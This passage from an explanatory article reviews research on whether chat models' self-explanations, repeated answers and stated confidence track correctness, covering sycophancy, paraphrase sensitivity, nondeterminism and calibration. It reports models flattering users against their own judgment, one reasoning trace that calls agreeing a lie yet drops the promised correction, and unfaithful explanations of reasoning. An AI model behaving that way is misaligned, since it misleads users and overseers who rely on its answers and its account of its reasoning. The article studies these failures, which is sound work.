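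The NSG also depends on the choice of predictor, because it partly reflects how much the predictor already knew. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 32B as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. They raised the accuracy of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that models acting as predictors may barely use explanations. The predictors guessed the output of small text classifiers, such as one that sorted biographies by profession. The researchers chose test texts so that the classifier was right on exactly half of them, which meant that a predictor that always gave the correct category would have scored 50%. Yet on several datasets, predictors that saw only the task and the category names scored above 70%, so they must have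 matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without having seen any of its output. Explanations added little to these scores.

The researchers then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that predictors would have to rely on the explanations. The best "explanation" just named the category, for example by linking Class_0 to "surgeon", without explaining how the classifier worked.

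These experiments tested classifiers, not chat models explaining themselves, so they don't refute Mayne and colleagues' results. Mayne and colleagues also subtract the predictor's performance without the explanation, which removes much of the first problem. But we still can't tell from a higher score which part of an explanation helped, or whether that part was true.

### People as predictors

Explanations may also help models more than they help people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the test with both models and 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, a "robot's" answer (actually GPT-4's) and a follow-up question, and predicted how the robot would answer the follow-up. They predicted again after seeing the robot's explanation.

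Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700, which is small enough to be chance. Their confidence in their predictions rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth report no group that looked at the same question twice without an explanation, so some of that increase might have come from the second look.

Explanations helped models far more than they helped people. On average across the types of follow-up question, they raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. The models first judged whether they could infer an answer at all, so part of this gain may come from a greater willingness to guess. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance. A large gain for models is therefore weak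 evidence that people will benefit.

The volunteers' comments suggest that they predicted the model's answers best when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. One explanation described programs that give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used it to work out how the model would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Another compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. It sounded relevant to the next question but didn't determine the model's answer, and a volunteer who inferred from it that the model would call police work dangerous abandoned a correct prediction.

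Hong and Roth acknowledge that explanations can improve predictions without being faithful. Their experiment also didn't test whether the robot's answers were right. Being able to predict what a model will say is different from knowing when to believe it, though it can help if the user can judge the model's rule.

### Training models to explain themselves

If self-explanations are often unfaithful, developers could train models to give more faithful ones. Hase and Potts did this by running a model on questions with and without a hint. They rewarded reasoning traces that let a second model correctly predict what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its trace to acknowledge the hint's influence. The researchers then trained it to write more traces like the successful ones and fewer like the failures, which included traces that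 falsely blamed a hint.

They scored the result by how well the second model could tell when a hint had mattered:

$$G = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected} \times \text{share of uninfluenced answers cleared}}$$

A monitor that flags every answer as influenced scores zero, because it clears none of the uninfluenced ones. Training raised this score by about 35 points. On one set of logic questions, the monitor detected 87% of influenced answers after training, up from 12%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Prompting models to reason faithfully worked much less well. For one large Qwen model, the best prompt, which described the test in detail, scored 25 points lower than training.

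In one example, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a donut her husband had been saving, and added, "I think the answer is no". Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no and gave reasons of its own. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and it still answered no. The training had made the flattery visible without removing it. A user who read the admission could discount the answer, but many chat products hide the trace in which it appeared.

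The gains carried over to some new situations but not to others.

| New situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar hints towards an answer | Large improvement |
| Hints on three other datasets | Up 28 to 47 points for a smaller model |
| Hints against an answer | Up from 53 to 57 |
| General related questions, after training on hints | No carry-over |

A hint against an answer could be, for example, a note that marks an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts also trained models directly on general related questions without planted hints, which raised prediction accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the models' answers becoming easier to predict, not from better explanations.

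Karvonen and colleagues used more varied training data, drawn from automated experiments that recorded how thousands of edits to real prompts changed a model's behavior. They showed two Qwen models their own conversations and trained them to say whether a particular edit would change their behavior. For example, a model might have to say whether its description of randomNum would change if max and min were renamed a and b.

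Both models also got better at judging whether a hint had influenced them, although the training had not targeted hints. They improved at predicting the effects of edits to conversations from a new source, too. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations without this training.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that the two models they tested, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, had special insight into themselves. They trained each model on data about its own behavior and on data about the other's, and each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. This seems to conflict with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations, but the experiments differ. Karvonen and colleagues trained small models to answer yes or no, while Mayne and colleagues compared written explanations from mostly larger models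 without such training. Models may still have a little private knowledge of their own decisions that this kind of training fails to bring out.

Yes-or-no predictions are also of limited use, because anyone who can name the edit can make it and see what happens. The parent would rather ask an open question, such as why the model chose this dose, and learn of a cause she hadn't considered. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to answer such questions. The larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, improved from 59% to 68% at correctly saying whether a hint had influenced it, but the smaller one did not improve. On other conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were often wrong.

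## Why the same question gets different answers

A parent who asks Claude for a medicine dose and can't tell whether its explanation is true can still ask again and compare the two answers. The answers can differ for four reasons, each of which needs its own test.

| Kind of inconsistency | What differs between the two occasions | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing the user controls | Ask the identical question many times and count the pairs of answers that agree |
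| Rewording | The words of the question, but not its meaning | Ask several paraphrases and count the questions with conflicting results |
| Context and pressure | The rest of the conversation, such as an objection | Count the answers that change after the objection, and subtract those that change without it |
| Time | The model or product behind the name | Put the same questions to versions from different dates |

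A different random draw, a synonym or a mild objection is most likely to change the answer when the model gives two answers almost equal probability. If it gives one answer a probability of 99%, such small disturbances rarely matter.

### Repetition

Most of the variation between answers to identical questions comes from sampling. But the way computers add numbers can make answers vary even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top-scoring token.

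A computer stores most numbers in a format called floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. The order of a sum can therefore change the total:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to affect the stored digits of 10²⁰, so rounding removes it. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative. The same thing happens with ordinary numbers if a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the two 4s are added first, their sum of 8 brings the total to 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

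Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why a chat model's sums change order. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can do whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and then add their partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The parent can't see how many other people are using Claude, so the effect is random to her.

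According to Thinking Machines, a chat model can answer the same question differently because the batch of requests processed together varies. An identical batch gives identical results, so Thinking Machines rejects the popular explanation that the differences come from processor cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order.

The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. To see how often this happens, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large downloadable model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

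Thinking Machines then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. The company attributes much of the slowdown to code that nobody had yet optimized.

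Rounding can matter more for models that write a long reasoning trace, because a different early token can change the rest of the trace. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing only the chips and the batch size changed one small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. People using a chat app won't notice much of this on top of the variation from ordinary sampling. It is a bigger problem for researchers who test a model at temperature zero and assume that any change in the answer must come from a change in the question.

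### Measuring agreement

A simple measure of repetition is the share of pairs of answers that agree. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, used it to test how reliably six models turned software requirements into logical formulas. They ran each requirement five times per model. If *n* is the number of runs and *n*ₖ is the number that gave answer *k*, the agreement is

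$$C = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose the parent asks for the dose in five new conversations, and four replies say 5 milliliters while one says 7.5. Six of the ten possible pairs of replies match, so the agreement score is 0.6. This score estimates the chance that two new attempts would agree, so it is lower than the share of replies that gave the most common dose, which is 80%. A split of three against two would score 0.4.

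Measured agreement depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. If the 1,000 Feynman texts have to match word for word, agreement is below 0.08, since none appeared more than 78 times. If only the words for his birthplace have to match, it is 0.98. If compatible statements count as the same, it is 1, because Queens is part of New York City.

For longer answers, researchers need software that compares meanings. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026) tested the two models on 15 questions about bird flu, asking each question 30 times. A separate model converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers calculated how similar the lists were. Both models had average similarity scores between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1.

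These scores look better than they are because the researchers rescaled them so that two lists with no similarity score 0.5. A score of 0.93 was 0.86 before the rescaling. Two answers can also score as similar despite a small but crucial difference, such as whether well-cooked poultry is safe.

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, tested several methods of comparing answers on 50 pairs. The method that best matched their own judgment checked for entailment, meaning whether the statements in one answer imply those in the other. They used it to compare answers to 270 questions that real users had asked about digital security and privacy. Each model answered every question ten times at its default settings, which for the commercial models included reasoning and web search.

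By this measure, GPT-5.5 was consistent on 97.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 94.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 92.2%. But a question counted as consistent if the average score over its 45 pairs of answers was above 0.5, which is a low threshold. Even if two of the ten answers contradicted the other eight, 29 of the 45 pairs could agree, giving the question a passing score of about 0.64.

In one case, a user asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection that most websites use, makes a site safe. According to one reply from Claude, HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check of the site's domain, but according to another, it guarantees only encryption. Both replies scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality, so a user who got either one would have had little reason to doubt it.

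### Rewording

Two paraphrases of a question reach the network as different tokens and produce different activations. Training tends to make the answers more alike, but nothing in the model's design guarantees that they will match.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change their answers when a question is reworded. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase questions from four benchmarks, then discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original wording or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged that 92% to 98%, depending on the benchmark, asked exactly the same thing. Thirteen models then answered every version at temperature zero.

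Average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3, but many individual results changed. The table gives the figures for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test. The fourth column gives the share of questions for which the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. The last column gives the share for which at least two wordings had different results.

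| Benchmark | Right on original wording | Right on average over all wordings | Original differs from majority | Conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

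These changes don't show up in average accuracy because gains and losses cancel out. Qwen 3 1.7B, a small model, got 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions right both on the original wording and by majority vote, yet the two results differed on 23% of the questions. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the highest rates across all the tests. Its result differed from the majority on up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of its sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results. On the two factual benchmarks, declining to answer counted as a third kind of result, so some of the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

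Faghih and colleagues propose two further measures. Reliable capability is the share of questions that a model gets right on every wording, and maximum capability is the share it gets right on at least one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in several wordings, and gets 60 right on every wording, 25 on only some and 15 on none. Its reliable capability is 60% and its maximum capability is 85%. A normal benchmark, with one wording per question, would give a score between the two.

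The researchers interpret the higher figure as knowledge that the model has but can't always retrieve. Luck could account for part of the figure. A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly on each wording would get at least one of six wordings right 74% of the time. Luck is a better explanation for questions with only a few plausible answers than for those about obscure names and dates, which are hard to guess.

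Some of the conflicts may have other causes. If 4% of paraphrases changed the meaning and each question had five of them, about 18% of questions would have at least one faulty version. Faghih and colleagues repeated the checks with several automatic judges and reached the same conclusions, so faulty paraphrases are a smaller worry. They also assumed that temperature zero removed all randomness, but the Feynman test shows that it may not on a shared server. Asking each wording several times would have shown how many conflicts came from randomness alone.

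Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and letting them reason first also helped, but neither removed the problem. The researchers then had models paraphrase each question before answering it. Six of seven answered more questions about obscure facts correctly, although the benefit was doubtful for several. Qwen 3 8B went from 2.7% right to 4.0%, but its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3% because it declined far fewer questions. Paraphrasing would leave a user of that model worse off unless she could spot the wrong answers. GPT-4.1 did better, with right answers rising from 39.4% to 41.8% and almost no increase in wrong ones.

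None of the 13 models is newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, which both date from spring 2025. The tests of newer models are narrower. Dalla Pria and colleagues also asked their bird flu questions in five versions that called for different styles of reasoning, such as thinking step by step or starting from a prior belief and updating it. GPT-5 scored higher across these versions than when it answered the identical question repeatedly. But the researchers compared the versions using the average of 30 answers to each, which removes most of the variation between single answers, and a user gets only one answer. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that rewording made GPT-5 more consistent.

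*MAWILE* (2026) tested models as graders of other models' answers. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict in about 6% of cases after changes to the material that preserved its meaning. On another, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict in less than 0.5% of exact repeats, but in 14% to 16% of cases after such changes. A parent who pastes in the same question three times and gets the same dose each time therefore can't assume that her husband will get that dose if he asks in his own words.

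### Objections and opinions

When a user objects, the model computes its next answer from text that now includes its first answer and her objection. Its post-training also affects how it responds. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), earlier research traced sycophancy partly to the human ratings used in training, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

Changing an answer after an objection can be sensible. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, they will object to 12 wrong ones and 8 right ones. An answer that draws an objection therefore has a 60% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for answers overall, so the model has good reason to check its work, but it would be a mistake to give in without checking.

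In an early test called the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues (2023) gave ten models classification tasks and then challenged their answers with lines such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%.

A rate like 46% includes changes that would have happened anyway. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, corrected for this with a control. They replayed each conversation twice, once with the user's objection and once without it, and asked the model to answer again both times. The effect of the objection is then

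$$\Delta = \text{share of answers changed with the objection} - \text{share changed without it}$$

The control can make a large difference. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection.

Researchers tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short stories, asking each model to judge whether someone had acted wrongly. The user then objected to the model's answer, either by stating the opposite opinion or by only questioning the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its judgment 38 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, and 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild question had the larger effect, at 22 points compared with 13 for the stated opinion. Across ten of the models, how easily a model gave way to one kind of objection barely predicted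 how easily it gave way to the other. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its judgments in response to either.

Both kinds of objection had much more effect on stories where the model's repeated judgments were split than on stories where it always gave the same judgment, a difference of nearly 40 points. Asking the same question repeatedly can therefore help predict which answers will change under pressure, but some models abandoned even judgments they had given in all 21 earlier attempts.

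A single rate of changed answers also combines corrections with cases where the model gives up a right answer. On the arithmetic problems, most types of objection made Claude Sonnet 4.6 redo the calculation in its reply far more often, and when it did, it usually reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing new work. When the user stated a fairly confident opinion, Haiku abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

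*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes a model give in to a user's pressure. Eight current models answered 200 questions with reasoning switched off, and a scripted user then pushed a particular answer three times. Where a question had a known answer, the user pushed a wrong one.

| Type of question | Conversations in which the model adopted the user's answer |
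|---|---|
| Established fact | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle where one clue disproves the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzle where 4 to 16 clues are needed | 29.7% |
| Quantity that nobody knows | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | 77.0% |

The two kinds of puzzle question used the same puzzles and clues, so the difference in results comes from how hard the user's claim was to check. On the harder kind, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't reliably solve the problem, but only 3.5% when they could. Most of these models gave in because they had no good answer of their own and the user sounded sure, not because they were hiding what they knew to please the user.

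Reasoning largely fixes this problem. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna the same puzzles with reasoning set to maximum, neither model adopted a wrong answer. Sonnet's result excludes some of the hardest problems, because some of its longest attempts ran out of space. Many chat products reason before answering, so the 29.7% figure probably overstates how often their users would see this problem.

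More reasoning helped less with personal choices, which have no answer to check. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the user's choice about 90% of the time with or without more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 44% to 25% with it. A user who asks whether to quit her job and mentions that she wants to will probably hear that she should. Yang and colleagues advise asking the question without revealing a preferred answer, and requesting evidence and opposing arguments when there is no settled answer.

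The low figure for facts comes from short conversations. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used another model to play a stubborn user who argued for up to 25 turns and adapted each message to the last reply. Each of the 100 opening questions contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The table shows the share of questions on which each model had asserted the false claim by turns 5 and 25.

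| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures are far above 1.3% even at turn 5, partly because the questions were harder and a few of the failures were errors in the first answer. The adaptive user also made a difference, as DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 50% of questions within five turns against this user but on only 20% against a fixed script. The counting methods differ too. Tang and colleagues stopped the first time a model gave in, while Yang and colleagues looked only at the last reply, by which time some models had changed back.

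Studies have reached different conclusions about whether emotional appeals sway models. Tang and colleagues found that models weakened their position after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 22% of plain objections. Yang and colleagues found that emotional language worked no better than repeating the claim. Yang's comparison is fairer because it used the same questions and the same push with and without the emotional wording. In Tang's longer conversations, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model was already weakening its position.

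In at least half of the surrenders that Tang and colleagues could check against a reasoning trace, the trace still contained the correct fact. In the traffic light conversation, DeepSeek's trace included a description of agreeing as a lie and a plan to add a corrective note, but the note was missing from the reply. A user who can't see the trace would think she had won the argument.

A parent may mention the dose she expects, and the model may agree because it can't easily check the figure. This is a more realistic risk than a 25-turn argument about a dose, which few parents would have. The parent would learn more by asking in a new conversation without naming a dose.

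### Changes over time

A user who asks Claude the same question in May and September may get answers from different models. Anthropic may have updated the model without changing its name, as OpenAI did five times with GPT-4o in about a year. It may also have changed the system prompt, the search tool or the rules for choosing a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began using a router, software that sent each question either to a fast model or to one that reasoned for longer, so two questions asked on the same day could go to different models. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from the menu at the launch, but users complained and it restored the model for paying users within days.

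The best-known study of how chat models change between versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found large differences. On a set of programming problems, the share of replies that ran successfully when submitted unchanged fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

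The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those replies as failures even if the code inside was correct. The test of recognizing prime numbers had a similar flaw. GPT-4's score fell from 98% to 2%, but in the first version of the study every number tested was prime. The model had switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime", so neither score measured its ability to tell primes from other numbers.

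The criticism is right about ability, but the change in behavior still mattered. Software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken after the update, however good the code was.

Comparisons over time also have to account for chance variation, since a reply from before an update can differ from one after it even if the update changed nothing.

Developers can avoid some of these changes by requesting a dated version of a model, often called a snapshot. Kim and colleagues used the GPT-5.5 snapshot of April 23, 2026, so other researchers can test the same one until OpenAI retires it, as companies eventually do with old snapshots. Dalla Pria and colleagues requested "gpt-5", a name that OpenAI can reassign to a newer snapshot. Even a fixed snapshot gives varying answers because of sampling and batch effects.

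People using a chat app usually choose from a short list of model names and can't hold the model to one version. They can read change logs, such as Anthropic's release notes and dated system prompts, or OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes. The parent can learn from a log that something changed, but probably not whether the change affects answers about children's medicines. To find out, she could keep a few questions whose answers she has confirmed with a pharmacist and put them to the model again after an update.

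### When variation is useful

Faghih and colleagues accept that different answers can be desirable in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Someone who asks twice for a birthday poem probably wants two different poems, and a model that suggested the same five business names to every customer would be of little use after the first.

Factual answers should change too when the facts do. If a manufacturer recalls a medicine or changes the strength of a syrup, last month's dose may be wrong. The dose may also need to change if the parent adds that her child weighs 13 kilograms, not 16, or has a kidney problem. A model that repeated its first answer would be consistent but would ignore what she had just said.

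## What consistency and stated confidence reveal about correctness

A parent who takes matching replies from a chat model as a sign that a dose is right is assuming that correct replies are more likely to match than wrong ones. Two correct replies must agree if a question has only one right answer, as it usually does, but two wrong replies may well differ because there are many ways to be wrong.

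Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of scattered errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. A user who asked twice would have seen that at least one of the dates was wrong.

If a myth is common enough in a model's training text, such as the claim that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, the model may repeat it every time it is asked. Many other errors recur in some attempts but not all. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. The right answer is 1, and a user who asked twice could easily have got the same wrong number both times.

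A matching second answer multiplies the odds that the first was right by

$$\frac{\text{chance of a match if the first answer is right}}{\text{chance of a match if the first answer is wrong}}$$

The table assumes a model that is right 80% of the time and always repeats its right answers.

| How the model makes its errors | Chance of repeating an error | Chance of being right after a match |
|---|---|---|
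| Guesses a date at random | 1 in 365 | 99.9% |
| Guesses yes or no at random | 1 in 2 | 89% |
| Repeats a myth every time | 1 | 80% |

Agreement between a model's replies is stronger evidence that they are correct when the question has many possible answers. A parent checking a medicine dose learns more from two matching replies to "How many milliliters?" than to "Is this dose safe?", because random yes-or-no guesses would match half the time.

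### Majority voting

Software can send a model the same question many times and return the most common answer. Researchers often call this majority voting method self-consistency. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 11 attempts will be right 75% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 25% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

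Voting reinforces whichever answer the model already tends to give. It works best when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer can then win with far less than half the votes. The winning answer alone doesn't show whether the vote was 11 to 0 or 6 to 5, which a user would want to know.

### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used the spread of a model's answers as a warning sign of what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly named the protein mutation G12C and sometimes wrongly named G12D.

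Their method has three steps.

1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. A second model checks which answers imply each other, and the software groups those that do. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group.
3. The software calculates how evenly the answers are spread over the groups.

In the simpler version of the method, which doesn't need the model's token probabilities, the result is

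$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{M}\ln\frac{n_k}{M}$$

where *M* is the number of answers and *n*ₖ is the number in group *k*. Suppose ten replies to the parent's question fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1.

| Dose in the reply | Replies | Share | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 milliliters | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 milliliters | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 10 milliliters | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

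The total entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten replies matched and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Farquhar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models that are now old, such as Llama 2, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording instead of meaning and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

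The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Ten replies repeating the chewing gum myth score 0, just like ten correct replies. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy doesn't help with errors learned from bad training data or with systematic failures of reasoning. It can also raise false alarms. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the software counted them as conflicting. The method also requires a lot of computation, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes an estimate meant to require less.

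In long answers, an error that follows another error is harder to detect. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, and these later claims were nearly four times as common as first ones. For example, a model that has invented a university for someone may then name a degree from it with little variation across repeated answers.

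### Calibration

A user can ask the model how sure it is instead of asking the same question ten times. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, just as it should rain on 70% of the days when a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. Researchers often sum up the gaps as the expected calibration error:

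$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{average confidence}_b - \text{share right}_b\big|$$

Here *b* is a band of similar confidence levels, *n*_b is the number of answers in it and *N* is the total. The model is 15 points too confident in the first band, and its confidence matches its accuracy in the second, so its error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated without being useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The same model got 69 of 100 answers right, so if it had stated 69% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been zero. But its AUROC would have been 0.5, and nobody could have used its confidence to find the 31 errors.

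### Changing the context of a question

Repeating a question word for word may miss some fragile answers, because the same wording can keep leading the model to the same mistake. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) therefore added a sentence that was on the same topic but irrelevant to the answer. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they noted that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career.

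The study collected 30 answers to each question on its own and 30 to the same question with sentences added. The less the two sets of answers differed, the higher the model's score for cross-contextual consistency, or C3. The study compared C3 with repeating the question, paraphrasing it and asking the model for its confidence, using 16 models from the GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Each cell in the table gives the calibration error (lower is better), then the AUROC (higher is better).

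| Benchmark | Repetition | Paraphrasing | Stated confidence | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 0.14 / 0.86 | 0.16 / 0.84 | 0.24 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.92 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.22 / 0.64 | 0.27 / 0.63 | 0.19 / 0.54 | 0.19 / 0.72 |
| MMLU (high-school statistics) | 0.38 / 0.58 | 0.41 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.60 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.23 / 0.86 | 0.25 / 0.83 | 0.33 / 0.50 | 0.16 / 0.87 |
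| HumanEval (programming) | 0.13 / 0.81 | 0.17 / 0.78 | 0.29 / 0.53 | 0.11 / 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.17 / 0.82 |

C3 had the best average on both measures in every row, but it was often only slightly better than repetition at separating right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4.1 on obscure facts, repetition did better, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.74. The models' stated confidence was almost useless for this on all six benchmarks.

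C3 compares two sets of answers, so a model that guessed in the same random way with and without the added sentence could in principle score well. This may matter little in practice, because Wu and colleagues report that a simpler way of comparing the answers kept most of the signal.

All the methods did badly on the statistics questions. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of these questions that the models tended to answer wrongly but consistently, even when the context changed. They suspect that the models share misconceptions picked up in training. If so, rephrasing the question would produce the same wrong answer.

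### How well current models state their confidence

Current models differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. On a quiz about reading charts, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 98%, and it was right 97% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was just as confident but was right only 84% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, averaging 89% confidence and 97% accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol may have seemed well calibrated only because it tends to state high confidence and the charts were easy. On a harder test, finding facts in a folder of financial documents, it was right 83% of the time, or 79% when the folder also held irrelevant files. Sánchez writes that models on this test stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.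 The test had only 41 questions, and Sánchez found that some of its results depended on the automatic grader.

The gap can be much wider on much harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model's estimates for the other 87 implied that it would resolve about 54, but it resolved 9.

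The estimates still helped to rank the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the 17, but would be wrong to expect most of them to be solved. Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely, and predicting success before starting is different from judging a finished answer.

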